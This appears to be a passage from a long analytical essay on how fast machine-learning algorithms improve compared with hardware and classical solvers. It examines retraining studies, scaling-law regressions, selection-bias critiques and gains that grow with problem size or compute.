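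The evidence for how much each idea contributed is thin. An earlier paper had found that batch normalization alone let another network reach its old accuracy with 14 times fewer operations, and Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with at least the 4.3x gain that came with GoogLeNet. These gains multiply to 60x, but ShuffleNet v2 used both ideas and gained only 25x in total, so their effects must overlap. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine unpredictably. They did test network size directly, and found that shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the threshold made it 2.1 times more efficient.

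The 44x figure covers only the final training run of each network. It excludes the trial runs used to search for an architecture, which can be numerous. Solver benchmarks also exclude the work of developing the solver.

### The rule about data

OpenAI wanted other researchers to submit new records to its list, so it set rules for submissions. Image recognition models could train only on ImageNet, without outside data such as other images or human captions. Researchers could use automated augmentation, in which software makes extra training examples from the existing photographs, for instance by cropping or mirroring them.

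This rule makes the task resemble a fixed instance, because every network learns from the same dataset. A developer can't reach the threshold sooner by collecting clearer photographs or correcting labels, so better data does not explain any of the 44x gain. Augmentation is consistent with this because software creates the new examples from the same dataset, without adding outside information.

The resemblance is limited because a solver's answer to an integer program is either optimal or not, while a network only has to label enough photographs correctly. Researchers also spent seven years designing networks around ImageNet, and some of their designs may suit it better than other collections of photographs, though MIP vendors had the same opportunity to fit their solvers to public problem libraries.

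The unit differs too. People who time solvers measure seconds, which depend partly on how well a program suits the machine, while Hernandez and Brown counted operations. A network that needs 44 times fewer operations will not necessarily train 44 times faster, because some networks make poor use of a GPU. But an operation count also misses gains from better GPU software and lower-precision arithmetic, and Hernandez and Brown give both as reasons their figure could be too low.

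OpenAI set no limits on training data for translation, the other task on its list. A translation record could therefore reflect better data as well as a better algorithm.

### How much the 44x depends on the details

The threshold was AlexNet's final score, and its accuracy had almost stopped rising by the end of training. It reached 78.8 percent after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the last 28. If its creators had stopped after 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated an efficiency gain of 30x instead of 44x. They saw no simple way to correct for this. The difference is fairly small when measured in doublings, 4.9 instead of 5.5.

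The learning rate, which determines how much the software adjusts a network after each batch of examples, had a larger effect on some networks. Researchers usually lower it during training. The recommended schedule lowered it in steps, and many networks matched AlexNet at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first step. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed the networks' final accuracy. If GoogLeNet was among the networks that had needed 31 epochs, its gain before the change was only 1.1x.

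Leaving AlexNet unchanged was reasonable, since Bixby also ran old versions of CPLEX as released. But he ran the new versions as released too, whereas Hernandez and Brown adjusted the newer networks to learn quickly at the start. They could argue that this only made the comparison fair, because researchers had tuned those networks for their final accuracy, and only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's score. They also point out that they did little other tuning, and that more of it could only have increased the gains.

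The 44x figure does not depend on the smoothing, because EfficientNet's creators trained that network, but they made a similar adjustment for the study. They shortened warmup, the initial period when the learning rate starts low and rises, from the usual five epochs to one. The network then reached the threshold in four epochs, fewer than the usual warmup alone. The paper does not report how many epochs it would have needed without the change. Dividing the entire 44x by four, the largest effect that Hernandez and Brown commonly saw from smoothing, gives a crude lower bound of 11x. Hardware gained the same amount over those seven years if it doubled every two.

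Measuring from AlexNet would inflate every later gain if AlexNet was wasteful, so another check is to leave it out. EfficientNet-b0 needed about ten times less compute than GoogLeNet, which appeared four years and eight months earlier. That is a doubling of efficiency every 17 months, so the rate does not come from using AlexNet as the baseline.

The paper also gives the period from AlexNet to EfficientNet as seven years in the abstract but six in a summary table. Seven is right, because AlexNet dates from June 2012 and EfficientNet from May 2019. The doubling time of 16 months fits seven years too, since a 44x gain in six years would mean a doubling every 13 months.

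### A higher threshold

Hernandez and Brown worried that the result might depend on their choice of threshold, so they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9 percent. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of the 2019 winner, reached that accuracy with 10 times less compute than ResNet-50. They give the period as four years and the doubling time as 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at the lower threshold.

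The rates at the two accuracy thresholds agree less closely than they seem to. A tenfold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 months, not 17. OpenAI also found a tenfold reduction in the compute needed to run a trained network between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, but gave the period as three and a half years and the doubling time as 13 months. Its list gives compute figures for the two networks that differ by a factor of 23, but states the reduction as 10x. Progress at the higher threshold appears fast on all of these numbers, but they do not establish that the rate was the same as at the lower one.

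### Translation, Go and Dota

The gains outside image recognition were faster, and the evidence for them was weaker. For translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown retrained nothing and worked from published figures. Training Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, had taken an estimated 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. A complete training run of the smaller version of the Transformer, published in 2017, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its creators said that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through. The gain is therefore

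4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

over three years, a doubling every six months. This was the study's main measurement for language, and it compares only two systems. OpenAI's list also shows that the Seq2Seq score came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that produce a translation together. Ensembles are an expensive way to improve a score, so part of the 61x may be due to a costly reference. A second comparison, between Google's 2016 translation system GNMT and the larger version of the Transformer, gave 9x in about a year.

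In Go, AlphaZero took 4.4 times less compute to train than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. It matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the compute needed to reach that level fell about 8-fold in a year. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its player from scratch and reached the old level of skill with 5 times less compute. The paper says this happened two months after the original player beat the world champions, while OpenAI's announcement says three.

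The Dota figure is especially hard to interpret because the original player trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, and the second player trained only on the final version. An unknown part of the saving came from not having to adapt to these changes. Hernandez and Brown warn that the results for both games cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single teams, so readers should not compare them directly with the rates for vision and translation.

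| Task and performance threshold | Gain | Period | Ratio of doublings, two-year convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 44x | 7 years | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10x | 3.5–4 years | 1.7–1.9 |
| Translation, Seq2Seq | 61x | 3 years | 4 |
| Translation, GNMT | 9x | 1 year | 6 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 8x | 1 year | 6 |
| Dota 2, OpenAI's first player | 5x | 2 months | 28 |

The ratio rises as the period gets shorter. One would expect this even if the long-run rate were the same everywhere, because people write papers about big improvements, and a short record often begins just before one and ends just after it. The figure of 28 for Dota reflects only that one team used much less compute to reach the same performance the second time.

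### The answer in 2020

On the evidence available in 2020, the ImageNet result fitted the older pattern and the translation result did not.

Training efficiency on ImageNet doubled 5.5 times in seven years, while hardware doubled 3.5 times by the convention, a ratio of 1.6. This is above Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 but below the 1.8 from Bixby's benchmark. Stopping AlexNet's training early lowers the ratio to 1.4, and dividing the efficiency gain by four lowers it to 1, which is still the top of Grace's range. Someone who read her survey in 2013 and predicted that neural networks would improve about as fast as hardware would have been slightly too cautious.

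Hernandez and Brown, however, compared every network directly with AlexNet, at a score that AlexNet had reached, whereas Bixby got his 1.8 by multiplying the gains between successive versions. Among the solver figures available in 2020, a fairer comparison is Lodi's ratio of 0.8, which is probably an underestimate but comes from comparing two CPLEX versions directly. Two years later, Koch and colleagues came closer still to Hernandez and Brown's design by comparing solvers only on problems that both the old and the new ones could solve. They found a 50x gain for MIP in 19 years, while image recognition gained almost as much in seven. The ImageNet result is therefore among the fastest in the reference class, and it may be faster than any solver record with a similar design.

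The ratio of 4 for translation is more than twice as high as any in the solver records, but it covers only three years, while the solver records cover many. CPLEX became more than 10 times faster with a single release in 1998, so any three-year period that includes this release has a ratio of at least 2.2. The translation record consists of one such jump, from Seq2Seq to the Transformer. It showed that machine learning, like integer programming, could improve very quickly over three years, but nobody in 2020 could tell from these two systems whether the rate would continue.

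A forecast for the following decade depended heavily on which result it extrapolated. Grace's range implies a gain of about 6x to 32x in ten years, the ImageNet rate about 180x, and the main translation rate about 1,000,000x. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forecast from around that time, extrapolated trends in algorithmic progress, budgets and hardware to 2030, using the ImageNet result as evidence for the algorithmic trend.

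OpenAI assumed that computation per dollar doubles every two years, which is the long-observed trend, but noted that the trend had recently slowed. The ratios for machine learning would therefore be somewhat higher if measured against actual hardware prices.

### What Hernandez and Brown made of it

Hernandez and Brown suggested that their result might continue an older trend. They found a 44x gain less surprising in light of the work on chess, Go, satisfiability and operations research, and suggested that all these tasks, like training a network, are optimization problems that people care about. They thought long-term exponential progress in AI would be more plausible if their result did extend such a trend. They called this an open question that systematic measurement could settle, and declined to forecast whether the trend would last.

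"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" says that seeing only small gains, such as a doubling every five years, would be a sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. That rate is a ratio of 0.4, about the same as SAT solvers achieved over two decades in the time leap experiment. A slowdown in machine learning by this standard would therefore match ordinary progress in one of the reference class's domains.

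Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates only on tasks that had received heavy investment and where the field agreed that progress had been large. They were unsure about other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning. They had therefore chosen their tasks partly because progress on them had been large, so Grace's advice to treat her estimates as optimistic applies here too. They also believed that 44x understated progress, mainly because it left out the work of first making a capability possible.

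In a part of the paper they call more speculative, Hernandez and Brown combined algorithms with hardware and spending. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25x improvement in ImageNet efficiency by 2018 and estimated that the "effective compute" of the largest runs had grown 7.5 million-fold, or about 23 doublings. Assuming hardware efficiency doubled every two years, hardware contributed three of these doublings and algorithms between four and five. The remaining 15 or so came from increased spending, as developers used more chips for longer.

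The multiplication also assumes that the average gain on the tasks in frontier-scale training runs, at that scale, was about the same as the 25x gain on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown measured the 25x on networks that needed at most a few times 10^17 FLOP, then applied it to frontier runs that were vastly larger and were mostly for other tasks. They defended the extrapolation by pointing to the faster gains in translation and games.

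### Surprise and the reverse test

The study quickly became a standard reference for forecasters. OpenAI's announcement also circulated under the title *AI and Efficiency* on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing the future of AI. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* names the writer Gwern and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah among those who discussed the result there.

The 44x gain surprised many readers, who believed that AI had progressed mainly by running simple algorithms on more hardware. John Wentworth was not surprised, and he explained why in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* (2021). As a student, he had made a simulation of chemical reactions about a hundred times faster in three days, mostly by rewriting it in a faster programming language. He also found that a widely used library counted word pairs in translated sentences by checking every possible pair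 against every sentence. Counting only the pairs that occurred reduced 90 trillion operations to about 10 million. In his experience, improvements like the second, which change how the work grows with the size of the problem, are either useless or give a speedup of 1,000x or more. Deep learning had seen no such breakthrough, so he considered 44x from ordinary improvements normal.

His stories make the result less strange, but they are weak evidence of how fast neural networks should improve. One person was fixing code that nobody had tried hard to optimize, while AlexNet came from experts who had strong reasons to make it efficient. The faster programming language saved time without reducing the arithmetic, so counting FLOP would have missed most of the hundredfold gain. Wentworth asked readers not to put much confidence in his view, which he offered as a hypothesis to keep in mind.

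He returned to the study in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023), where he called its test conceptually simple and warned that the doubling time had large error bars in both directions. In reply, a reader proposed running the test in reverse, by training old networks until they matched a new score, and wondered whether any realistic amount of training would bring AlexNet that far.

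An old method might not reach a newer method's score even with more compute. AlexNet gained only 0.3 points in its last 28 epochs, so more epochs alone would not take it from 79.1 to 92.9 percent. The reverse test would also require a larger network, and even that might fail. Suppose an old method can never get below an error rate of 15 percent, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its distance from that limit. If its error rate is now 21 percent, it needs 10 times more compute to reach 18 percent, 100 times more to reach 16.5 percent, and 1,000 times more to reach 15.75 percent, and it will never reach 14 percent. If a new method reaches all these scores with the compute the old one uses now, its compute-equivalent gain can be 10x, 1,000x or infinite, depending on the score the researcher picks.

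Epoch AI makes the same criticism of the 2020 method. Algorithms look less important when the threshold is easy, because old networks can reach it with a little more compute, and they look responsible for nearly all the progress when it is hard. Epoch estimates that the choice of threshold can change the measured pace of progress by about a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's own score, the easiest threshold that their reference allowed. They knew that harder thresholds would give larger gains and suggested estimating those gains from scaling laws, since training an old network to a modern score could be prohibitively expensive.

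## Statistical estimates from published models

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated how old methods would perform at modern scale without retraining any models. They fitted one equation to the published results of many models from different years. The equation predicts how well the methods of any year would perform with any amount of compute.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates rates of progress for different accuracy thresholds on ImageNet, which shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It uses top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's best guess is correct. The compute needed for 60 percent accuracy is estimated to halve every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 80 percent every 6.7 months. For 88 percent, slightly more than the best networks achieved without extra training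 data, it halves about every three weeks. Nearly all of the tenfold variation that Epoch reports therefore comes from thresholds at the limit of what networks could achieve.

### From a scaling law to a rate of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law with two inputs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training text grows.

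This law describes models that all use the same methods. To add progress, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both grow by a constant percentage each year. The equation becomes

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y0))

where Y is the model's publication date and Y0 is a reference year. In their main version they set E to zero, because they could not estimate it well from their data, and let A and B differ between test sets. If loss falls from year to year by more than larger models and more text can explain, the year terms absorb the difference, and Ho and colleagues interpret it as algorithmic progress.

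Their fitted values for the data term are β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. Doubling the training text lowers this term by 2.7 percent, and a year of better methods lowers it by 3.5 percent. A year is therefore worth a little more than one doubling of the text, or exactly e^(0.036/0.040) ≈ 2.46 times as much text. For model size, the values are α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, so a year is worth e^(0.004/0.068) ≈ 1.06 times as many parameters. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the two factors multiply:

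2.46 × 1.06 ≈ 2.6

One year of progress has the same effect as using 2.6 times as much compute, which is a doubling every 8.7 months. This rate is the effect of time divided by the effect of scale, and both effects are small. If the regression underestimates the effect of scale by half, the estimated number of doublings per year will be twice the true number.

### Vision

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation works the same way but predicts accuracy instead of loss and uses compute instead of model size. They fitted it to roughly a hundred networks, taking at most three from any paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks because these may benefit from newer software. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. If hardware doubles every two years, the ratio of algorithmic to hardware doublings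 is 2.7, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.8.

The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured falls within this interval. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the retraining study found slower progress partly because AlexNet's score is an easy threshold. The threshold explains little of the gap, however, because their own equation still gives a halving time of under eight months at AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63 percent. On the one task where researchers have used both methods, the regression gives a rate about twice as fast as retraining does.

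Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. They changed a network's date, compute and number of training images one at a time, noted the predicted improvement from each change, and averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order of the changes to get its Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms accounted for 65 percent of the improvement and compute for 35 percent. Over the whole period, Epoch AI puts the shares at about 45 percent each for algorithms and compute and 10 percent for data.

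More than 75 percent of the algorithmic progress made the use of compute more efficient, and the rest made the use of data more efficient. This makes vision look somewhat like the solver problems, where computation is the only thing to save. However, the equation counts training images regardless of quality, so it would also count any benefit from better images as algorithmic progress.

### Language

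Ho and colleagues used about 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, that had been tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to eight months, or roughly a 3x efficiency gain per year.

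After updating their data, Ho and colleagues gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months in the conference version of the paper, which they call a 90 percent interval. A halving time of 22 months means a gain of 1.5x a year, and one of 2 months means 64x.

The total rate is more reliable than the estimate of how it is split between model size and data. In the worked example, almost all the progress comes through the data term, but neither year effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers refitted the equation to random resamples of the models, one year effect tended to rise as the other fell, which left the total fairly stable. Anson Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to model size. So this fit can't establish whether progress in language, like progress in vision, mostly made more efficient use of compute.

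Ho and colleagues also estimated that the Transformer lowered the loss by only 4.6 percent. But loss responds so weakly to scale in their equation that an older network would need about 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3x to 45.7x) to make up the difference. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61x for translation is above that range, so either translation benefited unusually from the Transformer or the compute-heavy ensemble they compared it with made the gain look larger than it was.

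Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large. One reason is that early researchers did not train networks with enormous amounts of compute, so there is nothing to compare the newest models with. Bixby's total for CPLEX has a similar weakness, because he calculated it by multiplying many smaller gains.

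A simpler check uses only models that reached about the same loss as a well-known reference model. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 language model, halved every 14.9 months. Ho and colleagues give these figures less weight because each depends on a few models and on the choice of reference model.

The regression can't show whether progress was smooth, because the equation assumes a constant rate. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, they found markedly faster progress after the start of 2017. Placing the change at other dates between 2016 and 2020 made little difference. With so few early models, they could easily have missed a smaller change.

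### Telling better methods from larger budgets

Unlike solvers timed on one machine, published AI models differ in compute, data and laboratory as well as release date, and newer models are usually larger.

Suppose that developers double their compute twice a year and scores rise by 3 points a year. If each doubling of compute is worth 1 point, compute explains 2 of the 3 points and better methods explain 1. A year of better methods is then worth one doubling of compute, or 2x. If each doubling is worth only half a point, compute explains 1 point and better methods explain 2, which is worth four doublings, or 16x. Both explanations fit the yearly scores perfectly. To choose between them, researchers have to compare models from the same date that used different amounts of compute, and assume that those models used equally good methods.

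*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) challenges the equation's assumption that all laboratories in a given year have methods of the same quality. This assumption rules out, for example, Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. Differences in quality would not bias the estimates if they were unrelated to how much compute and data each laboratory used, but laboratories decide how much to use after seeing how well their methods work.

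Whitfill thinks the regression could plausibly be biased in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute and data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes all of this to scale. It then overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods instead make scale less necessary, a company with a technical lead might stay ahead with a modest amount of data while a weaker competitor spends heavily to catch up. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the regression overestimates algorithmic progress.

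Whitfill estimated the size of the error with a simulation. He took the dates and dataset sizes of the models that Ho and colleagues had used, but generated artificial losses for them with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression gave 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

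He also offers some evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the exponent for data, β, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Using 0.37 in their calculation while leaving β_year unchanged makes progress in data efficiency about nine times slower. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the range of compute in their data, where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes.

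Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and his formula suggests that selection alone could hardly explain it. For selection to reduce the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, a laboratory with ten times as much data as others in the same year would have to use it almost eight times less efficiently, which seems unlikely. But if the exponent is too low for some other reason, the estimate of progress is still too high.

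In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still believes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, because different approaches all suggest that such rates are possible. He also compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converting the difference into compute gives an efficiency gain of 2–5x a year. This comparison avoids fitting a trend to hundreds of models from different laboratories, but it depends on one pair of models and one exam.

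Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, they could look for events that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their methods.

Many developers also do not disclose how much compute they used, so researchers estimate it from the model's design or from the number of chips and the training time. Because of missing information, Ho and colleagues could use only about 60 percent of the more than 400 language models they had collected. A solver benchmark has no such gaps because the person running it times every program.

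### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, partly addresses Whitfill's objection. To estimate how compute affects scores, the paper compares models within a single family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2. Models in a family share methods and data and differ mainly in size, so the larger models' better scores do not come from better algorithms.

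The researchers used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability, so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated how much capability rises with compute in three LLaMA families, then how much the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute explained. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 each year. But each family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family they use. It is 4x a year with LLaMA 2, 5x with the original LLaMA and 20x with LLaMA 3.1, where extra compute appears to help less. The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs. Across all three families, including the uncertainty in each, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year.

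The comparison within families reduces the bias that Whitfill describes, but it assumes that extra compute improves every other laboratory's models as much as it improved Meta's. Like most such estimates, it also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, while progress at the frontier is how much better the most capable models would become if compute stayed constant. Catch-up may be faster because developers know the goal is reachable and can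 train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). Timing old and new solvers on the same problem also measures a kind of catch-up, but the new solver does not learn from the old one's answers.

Scher used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he picked the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

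The estimates for individual levels range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The 30,000x estimate comes from six models released within seven months, and Scher gave this level about as much weight as most of the others. Leaving it out lowers his weighted average from 57x to about 25x, so the median is more trustworthy than the average. Considering other evidence as well, he expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

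Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at first suspected that two unusually inefficient models had caused the high result. Scher removed them and got 44x for the weighted average and 16x for the median, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Recent models also use more computation to reason about each answer, which does not count as training compute. But he agreed that 3x a year was too low for catch-up.

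Ho's review also includes his own estimate, which covers later stages of training that most studies largely miss. He guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x, but says his answer might change from day to day. He finds the rate puzzling because six years at 10x a year would make a model a million times more efficient, yet the algorithms of DeepSeek-V3 do not look radically different from those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He thinks better data and efficiency gains that grow with scale explain part of the discrepancy.

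### How far above the solvers

The table converts the yearly gains into ratios of doublings, using the two-year hardware convention.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Ratio of doublings | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5x | 2.7 | 0.9–6.8 |
| Language, Ho and colleagues | 3x | 3.2 | 1.1–12 |
| Many benchmarks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 5.2 | 0–11 |
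| Catch-up, overall guess from MIRI | 20x | 8.6 | 2–15 |
| All training, guess in the review for Epoch AI | 10x | 6.6 | 2–11 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because they combine different kinds of interval, including two that are personal judgments. Still, every central estimate is higher than 1.8, the highest ratio among the timed solver records, which comes from Bixby's benchmark. The solvers in that benchmark gained about 1.9x a year.

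The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups and data behind them are not independent. Researchers at Epoch AI wrote or co-wrote four of the five studies, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch's database. The highest estimates are also based mostly on a few recent years, and solver records include periods of fast progress too.

For vision, there is little reason to think machine learning departed from the classical pattern. The regression's interval includes the solver rates, and the retraining study, which didn't need statistics to separate methods from budgets, found a ratio of 1.6. The case for a departure depends on language models, where a gain of several times a year would be clearly faster than the rate in any long solver record. But if Whitfill's factor of nine applied to the whole rate, the ratio for language would fall from 3.2 to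 about 0.35, slightly below what SAT solvers achieved over two decades. Language models have probably improved faster than solvers did, but these estimates can't establish how much faster.

Forecasters still have to choose a rate for efficiency gains in machine learning. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulates whether AI research by AIs could accelerate without additional compute or human researchers. This acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

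## Gains that grow with problem size or training compute

Most statistical estimates for language models assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. With classical algorithms, the savings often grow with problem size. Quicksort's advantage over an n² method, for instance, grows from about 100x for a thousand items to about 50,000x for a million.

Suppose a company switched to quicksort when its lists held a thousand items, and the lists then doubled in length every two years until they held a million. Over those twenty years, quicksort's advantage over the old method grew 500-fold, or nine doublings, while hardware doubled ten times. The ratio of algorithmic to hardware doublings would be 0.9, although the algorithm had not changed since the switch. If the engineers had timed both programs on the original thousand-item list every year, they would have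 found the same 100x speedup each time. People who time solvers on fixed instances use this second method, so their records leave out any growth in the gain that comes from larger problems.

### A survey of textbook algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to measure how much algorithms have improved. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with the problem size n, for example as n log n instead of n². The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

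For 110 of its algorithm families, "How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" chooses a problem size, divides the number of operations the first algorithm needs by the number the best later one needs, and converts the ratio into an annual rate. It compares these rates with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Ratio of doublings for the median family, two-year convention |
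|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.7 |

The rows cover the same algorithms and differ only in problem size. The median family reaches Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 between a million and a billion items, and at about a trillion items its gains exceed those from hardware.

Improvement also varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families hardly improved at any size, in some cases because the best possible algorithm already existed. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because someone replaced a method whose work multiplies with each added item. This variation supports Grace's warning about examples that people report because they improved quickly. In 2010, advisers to the U.S. president claimed that in many areas better algorithms had increased speed far more than better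 processors had. An earlier draft of the survey, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, traces the claim to one production-planning LP, which algorithms sped up 43,000x and processors 1,000x. This appears to be the LP from Bixby's slides, which gained far more than the average LP.

Progress within an algorithm family usually comes in a few large jumps. One example is the textbook problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the known method needed about n³ operations. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain, or 40 doublings in five years. The growth rate cannot be improved further, because a program has to look at every number at least once. Hardware improved far more evenly over the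 same decades.

These figures ignore constant factors, such as the number of operations a program uses for each comparison. They could therefore exaggerate the gains if methods with better growth rates also needed more operations at each step. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the number of steps for 65 percent of the families, and the gains hardly changed. They mention one important exception, a series of matrix multiplication methods with constants so large that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented them.

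The survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, so it leaves out neural networks. It also counts a change from one exponential-time algorithm to another as no progress, because large problems remain impractical to solve either way. Most of the speedup in MIP solvers would therefore not count, since branch and bound still takes exponential time in the worst case. The survey overlaps very little with the solver timings, but it adds a much broader sample of problems and evidence that the rate of progress depends heavily on problem size.

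### When one scaling curve is steeper

In machine learning, training compute takes the place of n. Suppose that an old and a new method follow the scaling laws

L_old(C) = E + a · C^(−α)

L_new(C) = E + b · C^(−β)

with the same unavoidable loss E. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the old method uses compute C, and the new one needs C′ to reach the same loss. Then

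b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

When the two exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger, the gain grows with compute as long as the two curves hold.

If 1 − α/β is 0.35, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.35, or about 2.2. If developers increase compute 4.1x a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64 each year and is about 12 times as large after five years, even with no new inventions. The gain then doubles 1.4 times for each doubling in hardware, which is above Grace's whole range.

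The example roughly matches the growth of 63 percent a year that Gundlach and colleagues give for Transformers measured against the LSTM. However, their fitted exponents, α = 0.067 for the LSTM and β = 0.093 for the Transformer, make 1 − α/β only 0.28, which gives 48 percent a year when the LSTM's budget is fixed. If we instead fix the Transformer's budget and calculate how much more compute the LSTM would need to match it, the exponent becomes β/α − 1, or 0.39, and the growth is 73 percent a year. The two results differ because the fits have different slopes, so the size of the gain depends on which model's budget is fixed.

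Growing budgets can't inflate a gain measured at a fixed performance threshold, because the measurement uses only one point on the old method's curve. Hernandez and Brown measured their 44x gain this way, so it does not include this effect. The regression of Ho and colleagues could include it, because newer models generally used more compute and f is constant in the equation. One method with a steeper curve could therefore look like a steady series of inventions in the regression.

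An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a direct test of whether gains depend on scale by measuring how much capability rises over time at several fixed levels of compute of very different sizes. The paper leaves this test for future work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) proposes a simpler test for a single invention, which compares it with its predecessor at a low and a higher level of compute. The invention is called compute-independent if the gains are similar at both levels.

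### Small gains from recent refinements

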